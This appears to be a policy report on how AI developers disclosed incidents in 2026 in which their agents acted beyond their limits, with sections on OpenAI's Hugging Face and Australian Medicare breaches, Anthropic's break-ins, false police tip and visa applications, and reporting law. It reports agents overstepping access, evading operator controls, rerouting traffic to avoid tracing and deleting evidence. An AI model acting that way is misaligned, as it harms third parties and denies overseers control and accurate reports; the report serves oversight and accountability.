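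OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice. If the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches ran from 20 July, the report was due on 25 July. The date of OpenAI's formal report is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline.

It is less clear whether the AI Act itself required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market, and argues that the reporting duty relates to market access. This argument is strongest for the research model, which OpenAI never planned to sell. But an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also executed code on Hugging Face's servers, and the argument is weaker for that model because OpenAI sells it. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a configuration with fewer safeguards than the one it sells.

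The agents copied private data and code, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. The breach does not obviously fit any of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches gives a clearer reason to report it than the Act does.

OpenAI told the Commission about the breach shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It may have wanted to cooperate with a regulator that was about to become much more powerful. The unit that uses those powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson later said, about OpenAI's report on a different incident, that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned measures.

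The Commission could in principle pass what it learned to the United States. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. American officials could then learn from the Commission about an incident at a company in San Francisco that California's law did not require the company to report.

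### GovAI's proposals

GovAI uses the breach to argue that current laws do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, open them to independent investigation or share the lessons. Its September brief notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

The table applies GovAI's seven recommendations to the breach.

| Recommendation | What might have changed |
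|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have reported the agents' takeover of its software store on 5 July |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that a test of an unreleased model was exempt |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have examined why OpenAI did not stop the tests on 27 June |
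| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI before 20 July |
| Specify what data developers must keep | METR and Redwood might have had exact times for the agents' actions, which they had to estimate |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have risked less by reporting what it saw in May and June |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | A regulator could have checked OpenAI's new monitoring, and other developers could have copied what worked |

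Voluntary disclosure produced a great deal of information in this case. OpenAI revealed its role a day after discovering it, and gave outsiders access to its agents' reasoning that no current law would have required. A company facing a compulsory investigation might let its lawyers control every answer. But voluntary disclosure depended on Hugging Face detecting the attack and on OpenAI deciding to cooperate. Arnold and Llerena add that, under a voluntary system, companies that reveal more face closer scrutiny than those that stay silent.

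Reports of near misses would not necessarily have prevented the breach. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover of the store by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. In those three days, a regulator would have had to read the report, see its importance and persuade OpenAI to stop. OpenAI's own experts had looked at the same evidence and let the tests resume. The report would probably have been more useful to other developers running similar tests if the regulator had passed on a warning.

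A more basic weakness of tracing is that an agent already evading its operator's controls might also avoid being traced. If operators had to label their agents' internet traffic, a victim could quickly find out whom to call about an agent that had merely made a mistake. But an agent evading controls might remove the label or send its traffic through someone else's computer, as OpenAI's agents often did. Operators could keep their own records of outgoing traffic as a backup, as long as the agents could not alter them.

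Independent investigations would also be expensive, and few people are qualified to carry them out. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's models to read the evidence in the time available. A government could require the developer to pay for the computing power, but investigators would ideally use another company's model, which would mean putting some of the developer's most sensitive records into a competitor's software. They could avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did.

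A safe harbour that covered too much might be unfair to victims. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of a test it knew nothing about, and promising OpenAI immunity could leave Hugging Face to bear those costs. GovAI proposes only to test safe harbours. A narrow one could stop others from using OpenAI's report against it in court, while leaving Hugging Face free to sue over the breach and prove its case with its own logs.

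## How Anthropic, Google and Meta came to disclose their models' unauthorised actions

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave other developers a reason to check their own records. Anthropic began its search two days later. By October it had disclosed several sets of incidents, and Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents. Many of the events were months old by then, and some of the affected organisations had not noticed them.

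### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Staff started the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each incident, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

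Anthropic considered the case of Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The model attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company. The third, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

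On Monday 27 July, Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the break-in. It told the public on 30 July, six days after it identified the incidents. If the break-ins count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, a report to the AI Office was due by 29 July. Anthropic did not mention such a report in its account.

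### What the first account got wrong

Anthropic's first statement, like OpenAI's, needed correcting. In July, the company attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By 31 August, it no longer thought these failures were the whole explanation (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

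On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Researchers had re-run the models from various points in the original tests and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself in the original test continued in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

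The first search had also missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) for METR. In one run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

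METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. It has at least eight weeks, compared with the six days it had on site at OpenAI. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### A murder tip and 20 visa applications

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

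Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. On the morning of Friday 9 October, the police issued a press release calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had told them it was planning to publish a report, and it published one later that day. The company did not name the organisations involved because some of them had asked it not to, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

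One of those organisations was the US State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, but the White House responded by telling all AI companies that notifying those affected was "not optional". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

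The tip and all the visa applications predate the September assessment. Anthropic's statement that it had found nothing else as severe may still have been accurate, since nobody's system had been breached. But readers would not have guessed from it that Claude had been sending false forms to the police and the government. It isn't clear whether the scan missed these cases or Anthropic considered them too minor to mention.

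### Meta, Google and the length of the delays

Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, 15 days after OpenAI's and six days after Anthropic's. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the earlier disclosures encouraged Meta to come forward.

Google was less willing to disclose. In September, after a press report, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the delay at roughly four months, which is how long the public waited. Google may have discovered the break-ins, or told the three companies, much earlier.

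The table compares the disclosures. A dash marks a date that the accounts named above do not give.

| What happened | Date of event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | What set off the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| An early Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Collecting transcripts for METR |
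| Claude applied for visas | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic's own discovery |
| Claude sent a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic's own discovery, though the police published first |
| Meta's disclosure | – | – | – | 5 August | Possibly the earlier disclosures |
| Gemini broke into three companies | May | – | – | September | A press report |

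Most of the delay at Anthropic came before the company discovered the incidents. It took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to tell the police. The earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July happened between 85 and 114 days before Anthropic found them, and the notices went out three days after that. A deadline for reporting known incidents, like those in the EU and the three US states, would therefore have shortened only a small part of the delay.

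Late notice can also mean that evidence is deleted before the affected organisation knows to look for it. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. The State Department heard about the May visa application at least 130 days after it arrived, and the victim of the January break-in heard about it after more than six months. By then, an organisation that kept its logs for 90 days would have had to rely on Anthropic's records to find out what Claude had done.

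Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and then nine days to tell the police. The second delay is harder to excuse, because the company did not need a lengthy investigation to warn the police that the tip was false, and each day would have mattered if the tip had reached an investigator. However, Anthropic may have wanted to understand all the cases before it contacted anyone, and the tip was less urgent than a break-in.

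### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models before their release. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. As in Irregular's tests, the model was running without its usual safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that agents powered by the model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then deleted the evidence.

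The institute's case makes Anthropic's own disclosures look incomplete. In September, the company wrote that Claude had not tried to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents it had examined. That assessment left out the institute's case, which Anthropic said it would study later. Anyone who read only the company's findings would have got a more reassuring picture.

The institute could publish its findings because it had run the test and held the records, and it had no product to protect. But an agent it was operating had attacked outsiders, so, like the companies, it had to reveal a failure in its own test. It also gets early access to models through companies' voluntary cooperation, which gives it some reason to avoid upsetting them. It can only see what happens in its own tests, so it had no way to discover that Claude was filling in visa forms at Anthropic.

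Independent researchers sometimes detect models' unauthorised actions without a developer's help. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's.

### What the companies have promised

The companies' safety policies deal mostly with what a model can do, and much less with whom the company will tell after a model has gone beyond its limits.

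*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) found no information on a framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The company's policy at the time committed it to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic security standard provided. This commitment depended on the model's abilities, so a break-in by a less capable model would not have triggered it.

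Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, provides for published Risk Reports, with rules on redactions and external review. Anthropic had tried out the idea in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that its models would act against human intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed their work. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53 covers its response to safety incidents. But SB 53 mostly applies to deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so it probably didn't require companies to report any of the incidents in the table.

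Anthropic made its most relevant promise in the September assessment, where it said it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". This goes beyond what the law requires, and the October report suggests that Anthropic meant it. But the company writes the criteria and can change them. It also did not commit to a deadline for warning those affected.

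OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to publish the results of its safety tests and its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them to protect safety or its intellectual property. Because this commitment applies to releases, it would not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. The framework also lists self-replication and undermining safeguards as areas for research, but does not set fixed thresholds for them as it does for dangers such as biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, OpenAI has since asked Congress for a stricter rule that would require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls.

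Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, comes closest to a promise to inform governments. Under it, Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. Google judges whether these conditions apply, and it could easily have decided that they did not apply to the break-ins in May. The framework contains no promise to warn the three companies.

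The EU's Code of Practice, which all three developers have signed, is a stronger commitment than their own policies because it sets deadlines. Like their policies, it does not require them to inform the victims.

### What employees can do when a company stays silent

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco finds that an agent has sent false forms to a government website, and the company's managers decide to tell nobody. The engineer can report it internally. Anthropic, for example, lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for concerns among its staff's reporting channels. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform the company's directors and officers every three months.

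If that fails, SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing some employees who go to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and from using a contract to silence them. This covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

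The engineer would probably fail the last test, because false forms are far from catastrophic and SB 53 does not require the company to report them. California's general whistleblower law would be more useful, since it protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected legal violation. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the forms, or the company's silence about them, were illegal. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or directly to a private company that the agent has harmed.

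The EU's AI Office has run an online tool for whistleblowers since November 2025. People who work with a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, and the AI Office can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are. EU rules against retaliation have covered such reports since 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but would struggle to enforce those rules against an American employer. Anonymity would therefore protect the engineer more than the rules would, although a company can often guess the source if only a few people knew about the incident.

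The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would give similar protection across the United States. It would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and companies could not use employment contracts to make them give up these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

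Some employees instead resign and speak publicly. The Next Web reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety. Resigning can draw attention to a general problem, but it is a poor way to report a particular incident, because people who leave lose access to the records and usually must still keep company information confidential.

### Why a company that looks harder appears less safe

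Anthropic has published more incidents than Google or Meta. Its models may misbehave more, or it may search more thoroughly and publish more of what it finds, and the number of disclosures doesn't show which. After the first two disclosures, made within nine days, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish a pattern across the industry. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 published accounts from four developers between July and October, but its author has tallied over 80 incidents.

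Counts of published incidents can mislead when companies search different shares of their records. In a hypothetical case, two companies' agents each cause 40 incidents a year. The first company searches 90% of its records and publishes the 36 incidents it finds. The second searches 10% and publishes four, so the first appears nine times as dangerous. The next year, the first company halves its incidents to 20 and publishes the 18 it finds. It still appears more than four times as dangerous as the second, although its agents now cause half as many incidents.

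Publishing the number of records searched helps only if the records are comparable. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. By September, it had found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. The rate fell nearly 3,000-fold because the search had widened, not because the models had become that much safer. The July search covered only cybersecurity tests, while the later one added a huge number of other transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

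Openness can damage a company's reputation even when nobody has been hurt. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and the finding received far more attention than Anthropic's decision to look for such behaviour. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued that people also need to understand what such results mean. More recently, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used models without the usual biological safeguards. It said nobody had stolen the models or accessed customers' data. The Next Web covered the disclosure under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

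That article also says the summer's disclosures led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models in its Risk Report, though the company added that its arguments probably still supported the previous rating of "very low". Raising the rating was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a company that had never searched its transcripts would have found no new incidents and could have left its rating unchanged.

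European law also gives companies a reason not to search for incidents. As The Next Web points out, its reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic's search showed that finding out can require reviewing hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that does this takes on deadlines, legal risks and bad publicity that a rival can avoid by searching less. Requiring every frontier developer to monitor its agents and search its records to a minimum standard would reduce the rival's advantage, though regulators would have to check the quality of the searches.

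One way to check would be to hide invented incidents among the real transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it found 45 out of 50, outsiders could infer that it probably missed about a tenth of similar real incidents, and judge the company's total accordingly. Anthropic's second scan passed a weak version of this test by finding all four incidents that the company already knew about. But four is too few to be very reassuring, and an incident unlike any of them, such as a false tip to the police, might be much harder to find.

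## The Australian Medicare portal and the duty to warn an affected state

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, did not notice. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and emailed the agency in September, nearly three months after it happened. Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to send that email.

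### What the agents did

During training and evaluation, OpenAI gives its models research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was an experimental model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the answer, it broke into the Medicare site.

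Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces OpenAI's account of what its agents did at four Australian organisations.

| Organisation | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics |
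| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Obtained settings and operational logs through a public mapping tool |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that were apparently public, and tried but failed to bypass access controls |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had seen anyone's medical or criminal records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct consequences minor, but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

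### Where the time went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released at a senator's request. The table adds two later dates from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). All dates are in Australian time.

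| Date | What happened | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence | 4 |
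| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | 4 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 5 |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to warn the agency. Journalists reported 84 days because they counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days, and a reporting deadline would not have made it look any sooner. It found the breach in a review of past training and tests that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), with AI flagging material for people to examine. OpenAI learned on 20 July of its role in the Hugging Face attack, which gave it a reason to look, and it found the Australian breach within about three weeks.

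A deadline could have shortened the next 29 days, which OpenAI said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could presumably have exploited it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that attackers using AI now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to the same article. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

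OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The email was about a "security vulnerability", although it also explained that an OpenAI model had used it. An outside researcher might normally report a bug this way, but it was a poor way to tell a government that OpenAI's own agent had broken in, because staff first treated the email as a tip about a possible flaw and only began to check it the following Monday.

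Services Australia was also slow to pass on the warning, a delay that a better contact at OpenAI's end would not have prevented. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

### What OpenAI conceded

Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and said it would examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Five days after the government told the public, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the breach and for its response.

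A parliamentary inquiry asked Altman to appear, but he sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice and regular updates, and said OpenAI was extending its review back to November 2025. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

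Kwon described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". That is not very reassuring, since neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the Medicare breach when it happened.

### Early or verified notice

Lehane said some governments want a "really deep analysis" before a company contacts them, while others want to know immediately. Waiting spares agencies from false alarms and gives the company time to correct its account. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, spread widely before outside researchers cast doubt on it.

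Whether the company should warn agencies immediately or verify first depends partly on how many of its suspicions are right. Suppose a review flags 40 possible break-ins at different agencies, and ten are real. If the company warns all 40 immediately, the other 30 agencies waste two days each on checking, or 60 days in total. If it spends 29 days verifying the cases first, the ten real victims go a combined 290 days without a warning. Early notice is better unless a wasted day does nearly five times as much harm as a day without a warning. If only one of the 40 is real, early notice wastes 78 days of checking to spare one agency 29 days without a warning, so the company should probably do some checking first.

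The Medicare case mostly supports early notice. OpenAI's investigation took 29 days, but Services Australia confirmed the flaw about a day after its staff started checking. The agency knew its own system and could test it directly.

A developer also cannot verify some facts from its own records alone. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian health data its agents should have been able to see, because that depends on the Victorian agency's access policies.

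The delay did not ensure that the notice was complete and accurate either. OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have discovered this after it sent the email.

Waiting can also cause the victim to lose its evidence. If Services Australia kept logs for the usual 90 days, the records of the break-in would have expired on 17 September, two days after it confirmed the flaw.

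### How a staged report would have worked

The table shows how a staged report, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, would have worked in this case. It assumes that OpenAI had to send a first alert within 72 hours of recording the breach on 12 August, an update two weeks later and a final account 30 days after the alert.

| Stage | Due | What OpenAI could have reported | What happened instead |
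|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 15 August | The site, the date, how the agent got in, what remained unconfirmed and a request to keep logs | OpenAI continued its own investigation |
| Update | 29 August | The files and credentials the agent had retrieved, and any corrections | Services Australia still knew nothing |
| Final account | 14 September | The agent's instructions, the cause and new safeguards | Services Australia began to check whether the flaw was real |

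The alert would have arrived 26 days before the actual email, but still 57 days after the breach. It would have been due on a Saturday, so Australia would have needed a contact who was on duty at weekends and knew whom to tell next.

OpenAI might not have had a final account ready by 14 September. A short extension would have done little harm, because the agency could have fixed the flaw and searched its logs after the first alert.

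### What Australia and Singapore have obtained

OpenAI promised to set up a taskforce with independent Australian experts to recommend better ways of notifying the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. In mid-October, the company said it was working with Australia on recommendations for a formal reporting protocol. Neither side appears to have announced a finished protocol.

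The government's plans for a law have advanced further. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, three of which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes at length:

- The government should consider mandatory, "time-bound" reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
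- It should explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses promptly, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. These restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyberattack.
- It should consider an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

A duty to report misaligned behaviour could cover much more than California's law does. But the second and third recommendations may conflict, because a company that promptly reports its agent's actions could be giving prosecutors evidence that it failed to prevent them. The government would need to decide whether the protection extends to criminal cases, and whether it covers only the report or also the underlying logs.

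Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 and has not said how many hours or days companies would have to report. It has kept the review's findings secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Other countries that want to copy Australia's proposals therefore cannot examine the evidence behind them.

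Singapore asked for faster notice although it had no known breach of its own. On 13 October, its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* notes that the company did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

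This promise is weaker than Kwon's because OpenAI decides when it is confident. OpenAI could have spent the same 29 days validating the Medicare breach, emailed Services Australia on 10 September and still kept its promise. A deadline that starts with a reasonable suspicion, as in the EU's Code of Practice, would prevent this.

Anthropic, which opened an office in Singapore on 14 October, has signed an agreement with Singapore's government that covers technical exchanges on testing models and responding to incidents. The agreement does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, although the Medicare breach involved one. The Straits Times does not mention any deadline in the agreement for reporting incidents.

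### What OpenAI owed Australia under existing law

Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to notify the regulator and affected people about certain breaches of personal information. But the duty falls on the organisation that holds the information, which in this case was Services Australia. There was no evidence that the agent had obtained personal information, so even Services Australia probably had nothing to report under the Act.

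The Cyber Security Act 2024 sets a 72-hour deadline only for reporting ransom payments (Protiviti, 2026), and OpenAI's agent had not demanded a ransom. Other rules require operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. The drafters of these laws assumed that the victim would know about the attack and the attacker would not report it. They did not anticipate that a developer might discover its own agent's break-in before the victim did.

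The break-in itself might have been a crime, since Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Head Topics later reported that no current law had been broken, but that police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prosecutors would generally have to prove that a person intended the access, which is difficult when an agent acts without instructions. Even a conviction for the break-in would not establish a duty to warn the victim.

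Experts had already warned the government about this kind of gap. In August 2025, a report based on the views of 64 experts found that no Australian regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The government instead planned to handle major AI incidents through its existing crisis framework, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. That framework can help agencies respond to an incident only once they know about it.

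### What a state without bargaining power can obtain

Australia has more influence over AI companies than most countries. Its planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. OpenAI apologised, flew in a senior executive and supported mandatory reporting, but only after the breach had become front-page news, and Altman declined to appear before the inquiry.

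Suppose the agent had instead broken into the statistics office of a Pacific island state with 100,000 people. The state could pass a law with a 72-hour deadline, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. It could threaten to ban ChatGPT, but a ban would cost the company almost nothing. A public complaint would cost the state less and might embarrass the company, but the state can complain only about incidents it knows about.

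The state could at least publish an emergency contact and make sure someone always answers. This would cost little and leave a developer with no excuse for sending a warning to a public mailbox. The state might also get help from its neighbours. Australia is already spending A$83.5 million over four years on cybersecurity in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and in 2026 it renewed an agreement with Singapore that includes plans to share more information.

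The island state would gain most from a common standard that larger countries enforce. OpenAI says it supports international standards for reporting incidents, though governments would set their own deadlines. Australia could require companies operating there to warn victims in every country, and penalise in Australia those that did not. If the law covered only Australian victims, a developer could warn the Australian government within 72 hours without telling the island state, which might then learn of the incident only from the news.

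## The United States government's reporting channel

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so the US government is better placed than Australia's to make them report incidents. But in September 2026, no federal law specifically required them to report dangerous behaviour by a model. Over the next three months, President Trump's administration pushed for reporting without making it a legal duty. It obtained a voluntary accord from six companies, told all AI companies that reporting was "not optional", published detailed guidance, and advised federal agencies to be more lenient with organisations that report.

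### What existing law covered

Older laws apply to some AI incidents, but only those that also cause a kind of harm the laws were written to address. CNA explains the main laws.

To protect investors, securities rules require a listed company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material to disclose what happened, when, and how it is likely to affect the company's finances. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed when their agents broke into other organisations' systems, although Anthropic filed for a public offering in October, according to Hoefer's article.

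Breach-notification laws protect people whose personal data has leaked. States have such laws, and federal ones cover industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws would not normally apply when an agent copies server settings or aggregate statistics, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, could pursue a company that concealed known weaknesses in its AI systems or made false claims about its safeguards. This discourages companies from misleading people about an incident but sets no deadline for telling them. The Justice Department could also use fraud and computer-crime laws against a developer that recklessly or knowingly allowed its model to misbehave.

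A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had not finished the detailed rules by September. A power company attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the law is not designed to make the agent's developer report what it knows.

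### The accord and the statement of 9 October

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. He also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. In US government documents since then, SI means AI and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

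Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that in the one-page accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. Each company needs an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems. The accord also provides for outside audits. These commitments focus more on preventing and detecting incidents than on reporting them.

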